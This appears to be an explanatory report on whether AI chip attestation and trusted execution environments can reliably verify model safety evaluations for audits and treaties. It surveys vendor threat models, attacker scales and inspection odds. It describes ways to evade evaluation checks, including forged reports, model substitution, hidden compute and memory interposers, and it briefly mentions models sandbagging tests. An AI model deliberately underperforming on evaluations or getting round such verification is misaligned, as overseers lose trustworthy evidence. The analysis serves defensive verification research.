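# Have AI chips been security-tested enough to support high-assurance verification?

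## What an AI chip is asked to prove when a model is evaluated

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind are the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Some of these chips can sign a report that identifies the chip and records what software it loaded, which is called attestation. Auditors and people who design international agreements on AI hope to use these reports as evidence that a safety evaluation ran on the stated model, with the stated test and code, and without interference. This property is called evaluation integrity. How reliable the evidence is depends on how hard the reports are to fake, which nobody can know until people have seriously tried to fake them.

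### Why a score is hard to trust

An evaluation needs a model and a test, which usually belong to different organisations. The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The auditor holds the test questions, which lose their value once the developer has them, because the developer may then train the model on them, on purpose or by accident. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper early.

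To evaluate a model, either the auditor normally has to reveal its questions or the developer has to reveal the model's weights. If the auditor sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, they arrive on the developer's servers in plain text, protected only by a contract and a promise to keep no logs. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks its main asset. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

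A third party, such as a regulator, a customer or a foreign government, is worse placed than either of them because it sees only the resulting number, not the weights or the questions. Trask and colleagues distinguish two failures that can occur when someone else runs the computer: the operator may read the data (a failure of privacy) or pretend to run one program while running another (a failure of veracity). Most commercial demand for secure hardware comes from the need for privacy, but the third party needs veracity, even when the organisation with something to hide owns the machine.

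### How attestation works

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same number. Hashing software before it runs is called measurement.

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and applications come last. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes two ways of checking these stages. Under secure boot, each stage checks that an approved party signed the next one and refuses to load it otherwise. Measured boot doesn't block anything, but it records what loads. Each stage hashes the next to get a measurement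 *m*, and a protected register holding *r* is updated to H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the two values joined together. The register's final value therefore depends on every stage and on their order.

Attestation lets a remote verifier check that record. The manufacturer fuses a secret into each chip and publishes certificates for the chip's attestation key. The chip uses that key to sign its measurements together with a random number the verifier has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report. The verifier then checks the signature, the certificates, the random number, and whether the measurements match the software it expected.

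If the software's build process is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected hash by compiling the public source code. Without a reproducible build, as Trask and colleagues point out, a verifier learns that the machine is running some fixed software but not which software. The hardware's key matters even more because, as Gloria Z notes, whoever holds it or can certify a new one can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements without possessing the chip.

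A record of what loaded would also be of little use if the machine's owner could later change what is in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the owner. The processor restricts access to the area and encrypts what it writes to memory, using a key that software cannot read. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data during processing. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

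AI models run mostly on an accelerator, a separate device with its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) can be extended to the accelerator. The accelerator needs its own isolation and attestation, and the TEE on the main processor re-encrypts data before sending it there. An evaluation on a GPU therefore relies on at least two signed reports, one from the server's processor and one that depends on security processors inside the GPU. The resulting claim holds only if a large set of hardware, firmware and software, called the trusted computing base (TCB), works correctly.

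### One attested evaluation, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a protocol that joins these parts into an evaluation. It runs as follows.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the audit dataset. This fixes what the eventual score will mean.
2. A TEE boots from a known software image and generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It places the public key in a report, which the hardware signs along with the measurements of the image.
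3. The developer and the auditor each compare those measurements with the image they trust and check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key. They now have grounds to believe that the matching secret key exists only inside a TEE running that image.
4. The developer encrypts the model so that only this TEE can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the code and the test questions. The TEE decrypts everything and hashes it.
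5. The audit code runs against the model in a sandbox, a walled-off space inside the TEE, so that malicious code from either party cannot alter hashes already taken. The output is a single aggregate result.
6. The TEE issues a second signed report that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the dataset to the result, and publishes it to a public log.
7. Anyone can check the signature, the measurements and the hashes, without ever seeing the model or the test.

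After deployment, when a user opens a session, a new TEE fetches the published reports, hashes the model that the developer loads, and aborts if the hash does not match the audited model's. Each answer can then carry a report linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

The hardware measures only the software image. Software inside that image computes the hashes of the model, code and dataset, and writes them into a field of the report that accepts any data. If an attacker has taken control of the image after start-up, the hardware will still sign the hashes, even if they are wrong. Everything from step 4 onwards therefore depends on the TEE staying isolated for the whole run.

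The audit also requires every participant to trust the company that makes the TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware so that each reader can choose which report to trust. Lying about the score may then require forging a report from each TEE, but the weights are less secure because breaking any one TEE is enough to leak them.

### The prototype and the pilots

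The Cambridge team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model from Meta. Memory in the enclave was limited, so they quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision (4 bits each). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering knowledge questions, summarisation and toxic chat. They repeated the runs on ordinary processors without an enclave and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with the model at higher precision.

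| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the work by only about a tenth on the same number of cores, but it roughly doubled the price because it required renting a larger machine. The lack of a GPU slowed the work far more, making the enclave about 100 times slower than the L40S. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their prices give that ratio for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is nearer 48. They expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

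The compressed model's accuracy was about seven points lower than the GPU version's, so the audited model was not quite the one a developer would want to deploy. To address this, the protocol has an optional preparatory step in which a TEE compresses the model itself and signs the hashes of both versions. This proves where the small model came from, but not that the two versions behave alike when asked a dangerous question.

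The prototype is a useful test of the protocol's practicality, but it provides no evidence about AI chips because the attested run didn't use an accelerator. The paper includes an attacker with physical access in its threat model, but it cites the TEE's isolation and memory encryption as defenses without trying to break them.

An earlier pilot did use an AI chip. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's weights and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. Researchers wrote the evaluation against mock versions of both assets,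 each side approved the code, and the enclave then ran it. The whole exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The write-up states that the trial was about joint approval, not attestation.

An evaluation involving real secrets followed in 2026, when two outside bodies tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it remained proprietary. Outsiders could not independently reproduce individual builds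 of the guest operating system. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google owned the model, ran the machine and was part of the process by which others would check it. That arrangement is acceptable to partners who mainly fear an accidental leak of test questions, but not to a verifier who suspects the developer of cheating. AVERI accepted it knowing about the uninspected code. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run, sent Google a confidential report, and published no safety score for outsiders to verify. Official interest is still growing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations of this kind.

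### Three claims that people may rest on a report

Someone who accepts a signed report may believe that the machine loaded the right code, that the test ran on the right model, or that the developer's chips ran nothing else. Each claim needs different evidence, and a prover (the party making a claim about its AI systems) gains something different by faking it.

Attestation comes closest to proving that the machine loaded the right code. A prover who could fake this would control the evaluation. It could drop the most dangerous questions, filter bad answers before the grader saw them, or run a program that printed an agreed score. It could do this by forging the signature, or by keeping the signature genuine and exploiting gaps in what the hardware measures. Gloria Z cites Trail of Bits' security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which heavily emphasised such gaps. Feature flags, environment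 variables and start-up arguments can all change a program's behaviour, and if the hardware doesn't measure them, an adversary can alter that behaviour without changing the hash. Measurements taken at launch also provide little evidence about whether someone has compromised the kernel since.

To show that the right model was evaluated, the attestation report must include a hash of its weights, and the verifier must have some reason to care about that hash. A prover who could fake the hash could submit a weaker or better-behaved model for evaluation and deploy another. Careless hashing can also allow this substitution. If the scheme does not fix the order of the values, or computes the hash too early in the loading process, two models with quite different properties may share a hash even when the hash function has no flaw. Even a perfect hash only identifies a file, so the audited hash must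 appear again when the model serves users. This is why the deployment stage of *Attestable Audits* matters so much to outside parties. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Attestation identifies the model that ran but does not show whether it performed to its full ability.

The hardest of these claims to establish is that nothing else ran, because a prover can get around it without forging anything. A developer could run the same evaluation on many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing the top scorer, and each of 27 such runs could come with a genuine report. A larger problem is that another model can run unmonitored on the same hardware. The software that manages a server can start a second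 virtual machine beside the attested one, which has no way to detect it.

Gloria Z gives a rough estimate for a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, in which 1% of the capacity goes unreported. The hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, it reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A prover who could also forge reports could hide more, because chips running secret training could appear in the records as fully occupied with approved work. Checking for this requires some evidence from outside the chip, such as power and network monitoring or surprise requests to repeat a declared computation.

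### What high assurance demands

Commercial confidential computing aims to make attacks by a platform's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", according to a Confidential Computing Consortium statement quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. That is a sensible target for a cloud company whose worst case is a dishonest administrator, but the technology was never meant to settle disputes between states. For a government hiding a military AI programme, the cost of a laboratory and a few years of expert time is small.

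High assurance means confidence that holds even if the prover is capable, well funded and trying to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades assurance on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a whole company.

| Level | Duration | Main access and methods | What it may miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's interface, a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Achievable |
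| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, staff interviews, repeats of internal tests | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

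AAL-3 is labelled "high assurance", but Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high, because its auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended. Only AAL-4 aims to give confidence against highly resourced actors who exploit every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and intend it for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China. They loosely estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, and their dates for the two upper levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

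Attestation matters more at the higher levels of this scale. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 it would be helpful but not essential, since the auditors already take much of what the company shows them on trust. At AAL-4 the audit's conclusion depends partly on it. In the sample finding that Brundage and colleagues write for that level, hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm that a company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion. An auditor could sign such a finding only after learning how well the attestation withstands attack. The paper's methods for AAL-4 therefore include destructive testing of hardware samples for signs of tampering, and red-teaming (authorised attack by testers) of the verification mechanisms themselves.

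They also name this work as a research priority in its own right, calling for independent teams to try to spoof attestations, bypass monitoring and build hidden systems. More pilots like those run so far would not supply the same evidence. A report forged with a stolen attestation key passes every check that a genuine one passes. If a verifier accepts a thousand reports without trouble, that shows the procedure runs smoothly, but almost nothing about whether a determined prover could have faked them.

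## Defining the claim and the adversary

A chip that is secure against a curious data-centre technician may not be secure against a government. Anyone judging the chip therefore has to specify first what its report is supposed to prove and who might want to fake it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, asks what an organisation would need if it wanted to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. For attestation, the asset is a claim about an evaluation, and the adversary is the prover.

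### Writing the claim

"The model passed its safety evaluation on secure hardware" is too vague to test. A usable claim gives details that somebody could show to be false. For example, it might state that on a given date, on host 217, the model whose weights have hash *M* answered all 400 questions in the dataset with hash *D*, the code with hash *C* graded the answers, and the score was 12%. An attacker defeats this claim by making any of those details false while the report still passes its checks.

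The claim should also specify the hardware configuration, because protection differs between products. When eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine, they exchange data unencrypted, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this data.

It also helps to write down what the claim leaves out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four jobs:

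- confirming that declared models and outputs came about as the prover says
- confirming evaluation results
- accounting for all the computing done in known data centres
- making sure that nobody has hidden data centres

An attested evaluation mainly helps with the second job. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule behind it addresses the danger. A verifier can't learn from the example claim what host 218 was doing or whether 12% is a safe score.

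### What the vendors promise

Chip makers publish their own threat models, in which the attacker is a dishonest cloud operator or an outsider who has taken over the operator's software.

AMD (2020), in its white paper on SEV-SNP, trusts its own processor, its security firmware and the customer's virtual machine. It assumes that everything else on the host is malicious and may be working together, including the start-up firmware, the device drivers, other customers' machines and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). This is a demanding standard for software. AMD's earlier versions assumed only that the hypervisor might contain bugs, not that it was malicious.

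NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs (GPU-CC) extends this model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can watch and alter the traffic between the processor and the GPU, load different firmware, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot.

The vendors consider some physical attacks. AMD covers the "cold boot" attack, in which someone analyses the memory chips offline. The vendors mainly exclude attackers who work on the hardware while it runs or who take the chip itself apart.

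AMD excludes from its threat model attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, while a virtual machine is active, because AMD says they are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. Intel takes the same position on interposers, devices placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Intel says its standard memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. An optional integrity mode on newer Intel processors can add some protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses.

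NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA aims to prevent interposers from leaking data or code, both on the link between processor and GPU and on the server's main memory. NVIDIA encrypts the link but relies on the processor maker to protect main memory. Intel and AMD both exclude interposers on main memory from the attacks they claim to defend against, so no vendor commits to stopping them on servers with Intel or AMD processors.

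### How exclusions become policy

These exclusions determine which weaknesses vendors fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an attack by a malicious hypervisor, which is in scope. AMD gave the flaw an entry in CVE, the standard public list of security flaws, and released mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attack by someone with physical access to the motherboard. AMD said it planned no mitigations because the attack fell outside its published threat model.

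The same thing happened with TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that academics with physical access to servers used this attack to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD TEEs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change Intel's earlier scope statement. AMD also treats many side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as patterns of memory access, as out of scope. AMD's *TDXRay* applies that rule to a recent set of techniques and recommends that programmers write sensitive code to resist them.

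Anyone who judges a chip by its CVE entries will miss attacks that matter a great deal for verification. Intel did not plan to issue an entry for the interposer attacks that preceded TEE.fail, even though those attacks could expose attestation keys. A chip may have no CVE entries for physical attacks only because its vendor does not issue them.

All of this is public and reasonable. Intel tells those who rely on its reports that they "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". For a cloud customer, that usually means checking that the provider has locked cages, cameras and vetted staff, but under a treaty the guards may work for the party being inspected.

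### When the operator is the suspect

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect a tenant's workloads even from the company that provides the infrastructure. In verification, the infrastructure operator is the party with something to hide, and it may also be the tenant.

AMD's threat model relies on the software inside the virtual machine to protect itself. A developer that evaluates its own model on its own servers may both supply that software and control the host. It can then make the two work together, even though the hardware isolates them from each other. This isolation helps a verifier only if the verifier has approved everything inside the virtual machine that could affect the evaluation result.

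"Confidential Bare-Metal", one of NVIDIA's newer products, serves a commercial need very different from a verifier's. Model owners operate and verify the environment themselves, and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This suits a laboratory that wants to protect its weights on someone else's premises, but an outside verifier would have to rely on the model owner, the party being checked, to both run and verify the environment.

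Gloria Z contrasts the commercial adversary, who wants to cut corners, with the treaty adversary, a state that wants to train models covertly. The state may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector arrived, and may also have a large intelligence service and leverage over hardware vendors. She concludes that relying only on vendors headquartered in one country is probably unacceptable. Baker and colleagues also call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for verification features built into chips. The vendors' reasons for their exclusions look weak against a state adversary.

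| Excluded attack | Why a vendor can exclude it | What changes in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer on running memory | It takes local access and resources | The prover owns the server and has a laboratory |
| Opening the GPU's package | It will probably ruin the chip | The prover owns thousands of chips and can afford to ruin some |
| Many side channels | Careful programming can resist them | The prover can observe its own host for months |
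| Denial of service | The host can always switch a machine off | The prover can abort a run that it expects to go badly and blame a fault |

Denial of service is a threat even though it forges nothing, because a prover who can abort runs freely can keep only the favorable ones. A verifier therefore needs a record of every run that started as well as every run that finished.

### A scale for attackers

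"State-level adversary" is still a loose term. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* makes it somewhat more precise by defining five levels of operational capacity (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. Each level describes a single operation, and the same state can run operations at several levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
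| OC1, amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
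| OC5, top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Hiding a model that might shift the military balance could plausibly be one of them.

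RAND gives several reasons not to underestimate the most capable attackers. Estimates of an attack's cost usually include development, but a state that already has the tools pays much less to use them again. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Of the 38 ways of stealing weights RAND catalogued, eight are probably infeasible for anyone below OC4. Experts also agreed less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels.

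The scale needs one adjustment before it fits verification. RAND designed it for theft, and most of its attackers begin with no access to the target. A prover begins with lawful possession of the machine, which can help more than a large budget. TEE.fail describes an attack by a small academic team that had physical access to the server. A threat model for attestation should therefore record capacity and access separately, because a rating of "OC3" alone would suggest that a small team could not carry out such an attack.

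Even for stopping theft, RAND lists confidential computing as only one of the measures for systems that must withstand OC4, alongside isolated storage, heavier guarding and hardware limits on how fast data can leave.

### An adversary who fears getting caught

A treaty prover has to keep looking honest, while a thief may not need to. If a forgery is discovered, the agreement may collapse and rivals may resume whatever they had agreed to stop. Cryptographers call such an attacker a covert adversary, a term that Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007. A covert adversary will break any rule, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. The verifier can therefore tolerate a system that can be cheated if the chance of detection is high enough.

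The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose the prover gains *G* from a successful forgery, loses *C* if caught, and is caught with probability *p*. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *C*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, any *p* above 10% is enough to deter. If the gain would be nineteen times the loss, which a government might believe about a decisive military lead, *p* has to exceed 95%.

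The real value of *p* may be lower than it looks. A prover can buy identical servers and practise in private until the attack works reliably and leaves no marks, so the verifier faces only attacks that have already worked on the same hardware. The verifier also has to show that what it detected was cheating. A hash mismatch may be evidence of fraud, but a software bug or a faulty memory chip can also cause one. If the prover can pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, the effective *p* halves.

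### What inspection can find

Random inspection is one way to raise *p*. Suppose a prover has compromised one of its 500 hosts, and the verifier picks hosts to inspect at random. If inspectors always recognise a compromised host, the chance of finding it is the number of hosts inspected divided by 500. Inspecting 50 hosts gives a 10% chance, and a 95% chance requires inspecting 475.

Sampling works much better against widespread cheating. If the prover has compromised ten hosts, 50 inspections have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and 129 inspections are enough for 95%. Random inspection is therefore useful for checking a claim such as "nearly all of this data centre ran the declared software".

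An evaluation may need only one host. If one of 500 hosts is compromised and the prover chooses which to use, it will choose that one, so the 499 uncompromised hosts do not make the result more reliable. A single forged evaluation may be all the prover needs if it clears a dangerous model for release.

Repeated inspections help only if the evidence remains in place. If inspectors check a new random sample of 50 hosts every month, they need 29 months to reach a 95% chance of finding a single compromised host. A prover can remove an interposer in far less time.

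The calculation also assumed that inspectors always recognise a compromised host. If they recognise one with probability *s*, the chance of finding it is *s* multiplied by the share of hosts inspected. When *s* is one half, inspecting all 500 machines still misses the compromised one half the time. If the prover has extracted an attestation key without leaving a trace, *s* is zero, and even inspecting every host finds nothing. The prover may have taken the key before inspections began, and can keep signing false reports with it for as long as verifiers accept it.

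The verifier can reduce the risk by choosing the host at random just before the evaluation, which leaves a 1 in 500 chance of picking the single compromised machine. This works only if the verifier can tie the report to the chosen machine. If it accepts a signature from any genuine chip, the prover can run the evaluation anywhere and sign with the stolen key. Intel notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold, so a verifier could keep a register of approved machines. A register limits which keys a forger can use, but it does not reveal whether someone has copied one of them.

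### Whether every audit needs to withstand a state

A state-level adversary is arguably the wrong standard for audits inside one country. A company that forges a report there risks prosecution, and its employees can go to a regulator or a journalist. The company probably can't get a chip maker to certify false keys. Requiring proof of security against OC5 would also rule out attested evaluations for years, often leaving only an unverified promise in the meantime. Baker and colleagues want verification that works even against states determined to conceal violations. They expect on-chip and off-chip methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They also note that verification helps domestic regulation, and that whistleblower programmes are comparatively simple and ready to use.

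The objection is right that a weaker standard is enough for several claims. It can support a claim that a cloud provider's staff did not read the auditor's questions, because the vendors designed for that situation. It can also support a claim that a developer renting machines from an independent cloud company ran the agreed test on the agreed model, provided that the two do not collude and the cloud company guards its servers. It is also enough when the concern is that a few employees might quietly improve a score before a launch. RAND's OC3 includes insiders of that kind.

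The case for assuming a weaker domestic adversary is less convincing when the developer owns the data centre. A leading AI company can easily afford the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, and it has as much physical access to its servers as a government would. The threat of prosecution reduces the temptation to cheat, and needing accomplices raises the chance of exposure, but neither makes memory harder to tap. A domestic threat model can reasonably assume a smaller team, less time and honest suppliers. It should assume that the developer lacks physical access only if an independent party controls the building.

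### A template

The form below collects these choices, with illustrative entries for a domestic audit and a treaty. "Tolerable failure" means the amount of undetected cheating the verifier could accept. The verifier has to set this amount before testing begins, or they will be tempted to settle for whatever the chip turns out to provide. The last row is included because, as Gloria Z notes, machines running old firmware should count as insecure as soon as someone discovers a flaw in it.

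| Entry | Domestic audit on a rented cloud | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model *M* scored *S* on test *D* under code *C*, on a named type of host | The same, on one identified host that the verifier chose |
| Not claimed | That no other models ran; that the score means the model is safe | The same, unless other evidence covers them |
| Adversary's capacity | OC3 | OC5 |
| Adversary's access | Host software, but not the building | Full possession before, during and after the run |
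| Suppliers | Honest | Possibly under the prover's influence |
| Cost of getting caught | High compared with the gain | Possibly low compared with the gain |
| Tolerable failure | An occasional false report that a later audit would expose | No more than a 5% chance that even one forged report clears a restricted model |
| Claim lapses when | The vendor announces a flaw in that version | Anyone demonstrates a relevant attack, including one the vendor calls out of scope |

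## Tracing what the chip's report depends on

Once the claim and the adversary are written down, the verifier can list everything that has to work for the claim to be true. Most of the list is hardware and software that the verifier never sees. The verifier sees only a few signed reports, certificates and hashes.

### Working backwards from the claim

To build the list, the verifier asks three questions about each item in the report: what produced it, what could later change the facts without changing the item, and who else could produce an identical one. Every answer adds a component, and the verifier asks the same questions about that component, stopping only at things it has to accept without evidence.

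In the earlier example, the model with hash *M* scored 12% on host 217. Software inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) computed *M*, so the report depends on that software and the processor that isolates it. The CVM then copied the weights to the GPU, which used that copy to answer the questions. Someone could alter the copy without changing *M*, so the report also depends on the GPU's memory and the link to it. Anyone with the attestation key could sign an identical report, so it also depends on the key, the circuits that guard it and the company that vouches for it.

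A component belongs on the list if its failure could make the claim false while the report still passes. A server's power supply doesn't qualify, because its failure would stop the run without forging a report. A flaw in just one of the components that do qualify may be enough to let a false claim pass. If ten of them each had an independent 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%.

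NVIDIA's H100 is the natural chip to trace because its Hopper generation introduced the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs (GPU-CC). NVIDIA publishes overviews of the system but few specifications. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who reconstructed it from the outside.

### From the fused key to the signed report

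Each H100 has a unique, permanent secret fused into it, called its Device Identity Key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host.

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up from the fused secret and measurements of particular firmware. If that firmware changes, the attestation key should change too. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

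The verifier follows these signatures up a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device's identity. The driver (the software through which the CVM operates the GPU) supplies the three above them, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root certificate authority (an organisation whose signature vouches for other keys). A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy instead. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

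The report holds 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads the expected hashes for those versions from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report's measurements. NVIDIA measures only selected parts of the GPU's state, because measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical. A match therefore shows that the selected parts are as NVIDIA released them, but the release could still have flaws.

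After a successful check, software in the CVM marks the GPU as ready for work. NVIDIA (2025) explains in the August 2025 release notes for its trusted computing software that users can also set this mark by hand. A GPU can therefore run work without anyone having attested it, so an outside verifier has to demand the attestation report. The GPU also has a developer mode that exposes its performance counters. The ready mark is already set in this mode, but attestation fails, so a verifier who requires attestation would notice.

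The GPU's report does not identify the AI model, because the hash of the weights comes from the CVM. The verifier also depends on the CVM to identify which GPU did the work. A compromised CVM could pass on a report from a genuine GPU and send the evaluation elsewhere.

### What NVIDIA controls

NVIDIA designs the chip, fuses a key into it, certifies that key, signs the firmware, publishes the expected hashes and answers revocation queries. It also offers a remote verification service. A verifier can run its own checking software instead, but that software still needs NVIDIA's certificates and expected hashes.

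The provisioning authority is the most sensitive of these roles, because whoever controls its signing key can certify false keys and forge reports without a GPU. Keeping the Device Identity Key inside the finished chip doesn't prevent this, or protect against copies of the key that someone might have made at the factory.

A treaty verifier would want to know whether the chip generates its own secret or factory equipment supplies it, whether any copy survives, and who can use the certificate authority's keys. A log of every certificate issued would also help, because inspectors could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips made. The comparison wouldn't expose a copied key, but it would make it harder to certify chips that don't exist.

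NVIDIA could also revoke an honest prover's certificates, which would make genuine reports fail verification. A country that relied on NVIDIA's reports to prove its compliance would need some protection against this, particularly if the other party to the agreement were NVIDIA's home government.

### The three security processors

Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work:

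- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the code for the GPU System Processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, agrees encryption keys with the driver and carries out the driver's commands.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected memory, switches the GPU into confidential mode, produces attestation reports and erases memory after use.

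Some boards carry an external Microchip security chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP starts. On those boards, the AI chip's report also depends on a second company's product.

This division of labour is partly inferred. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation and the set-up of confidential mode to the FSP, but NVIDIA's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues conclude that the difference doesn't matter for security, because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but a laboratory hired to attack the attestation key needs to know which circuits handle it. Their study describes the key in the fuses as accessible only to SEC2, yet links the matching certificate to the GSP's permanent start-up code. NVIDIA could resolve this by publishing a diagram.

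All three processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. These measures stop a prover from installing its own firmware, but they don't help if NVIDIA's signed firmware contains a mistake. A flaw in whichever processor signs the reports would be especially serious, because an attacker might use it to sign false measurements without extracting the key.

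### The encrypted session and the protected memory

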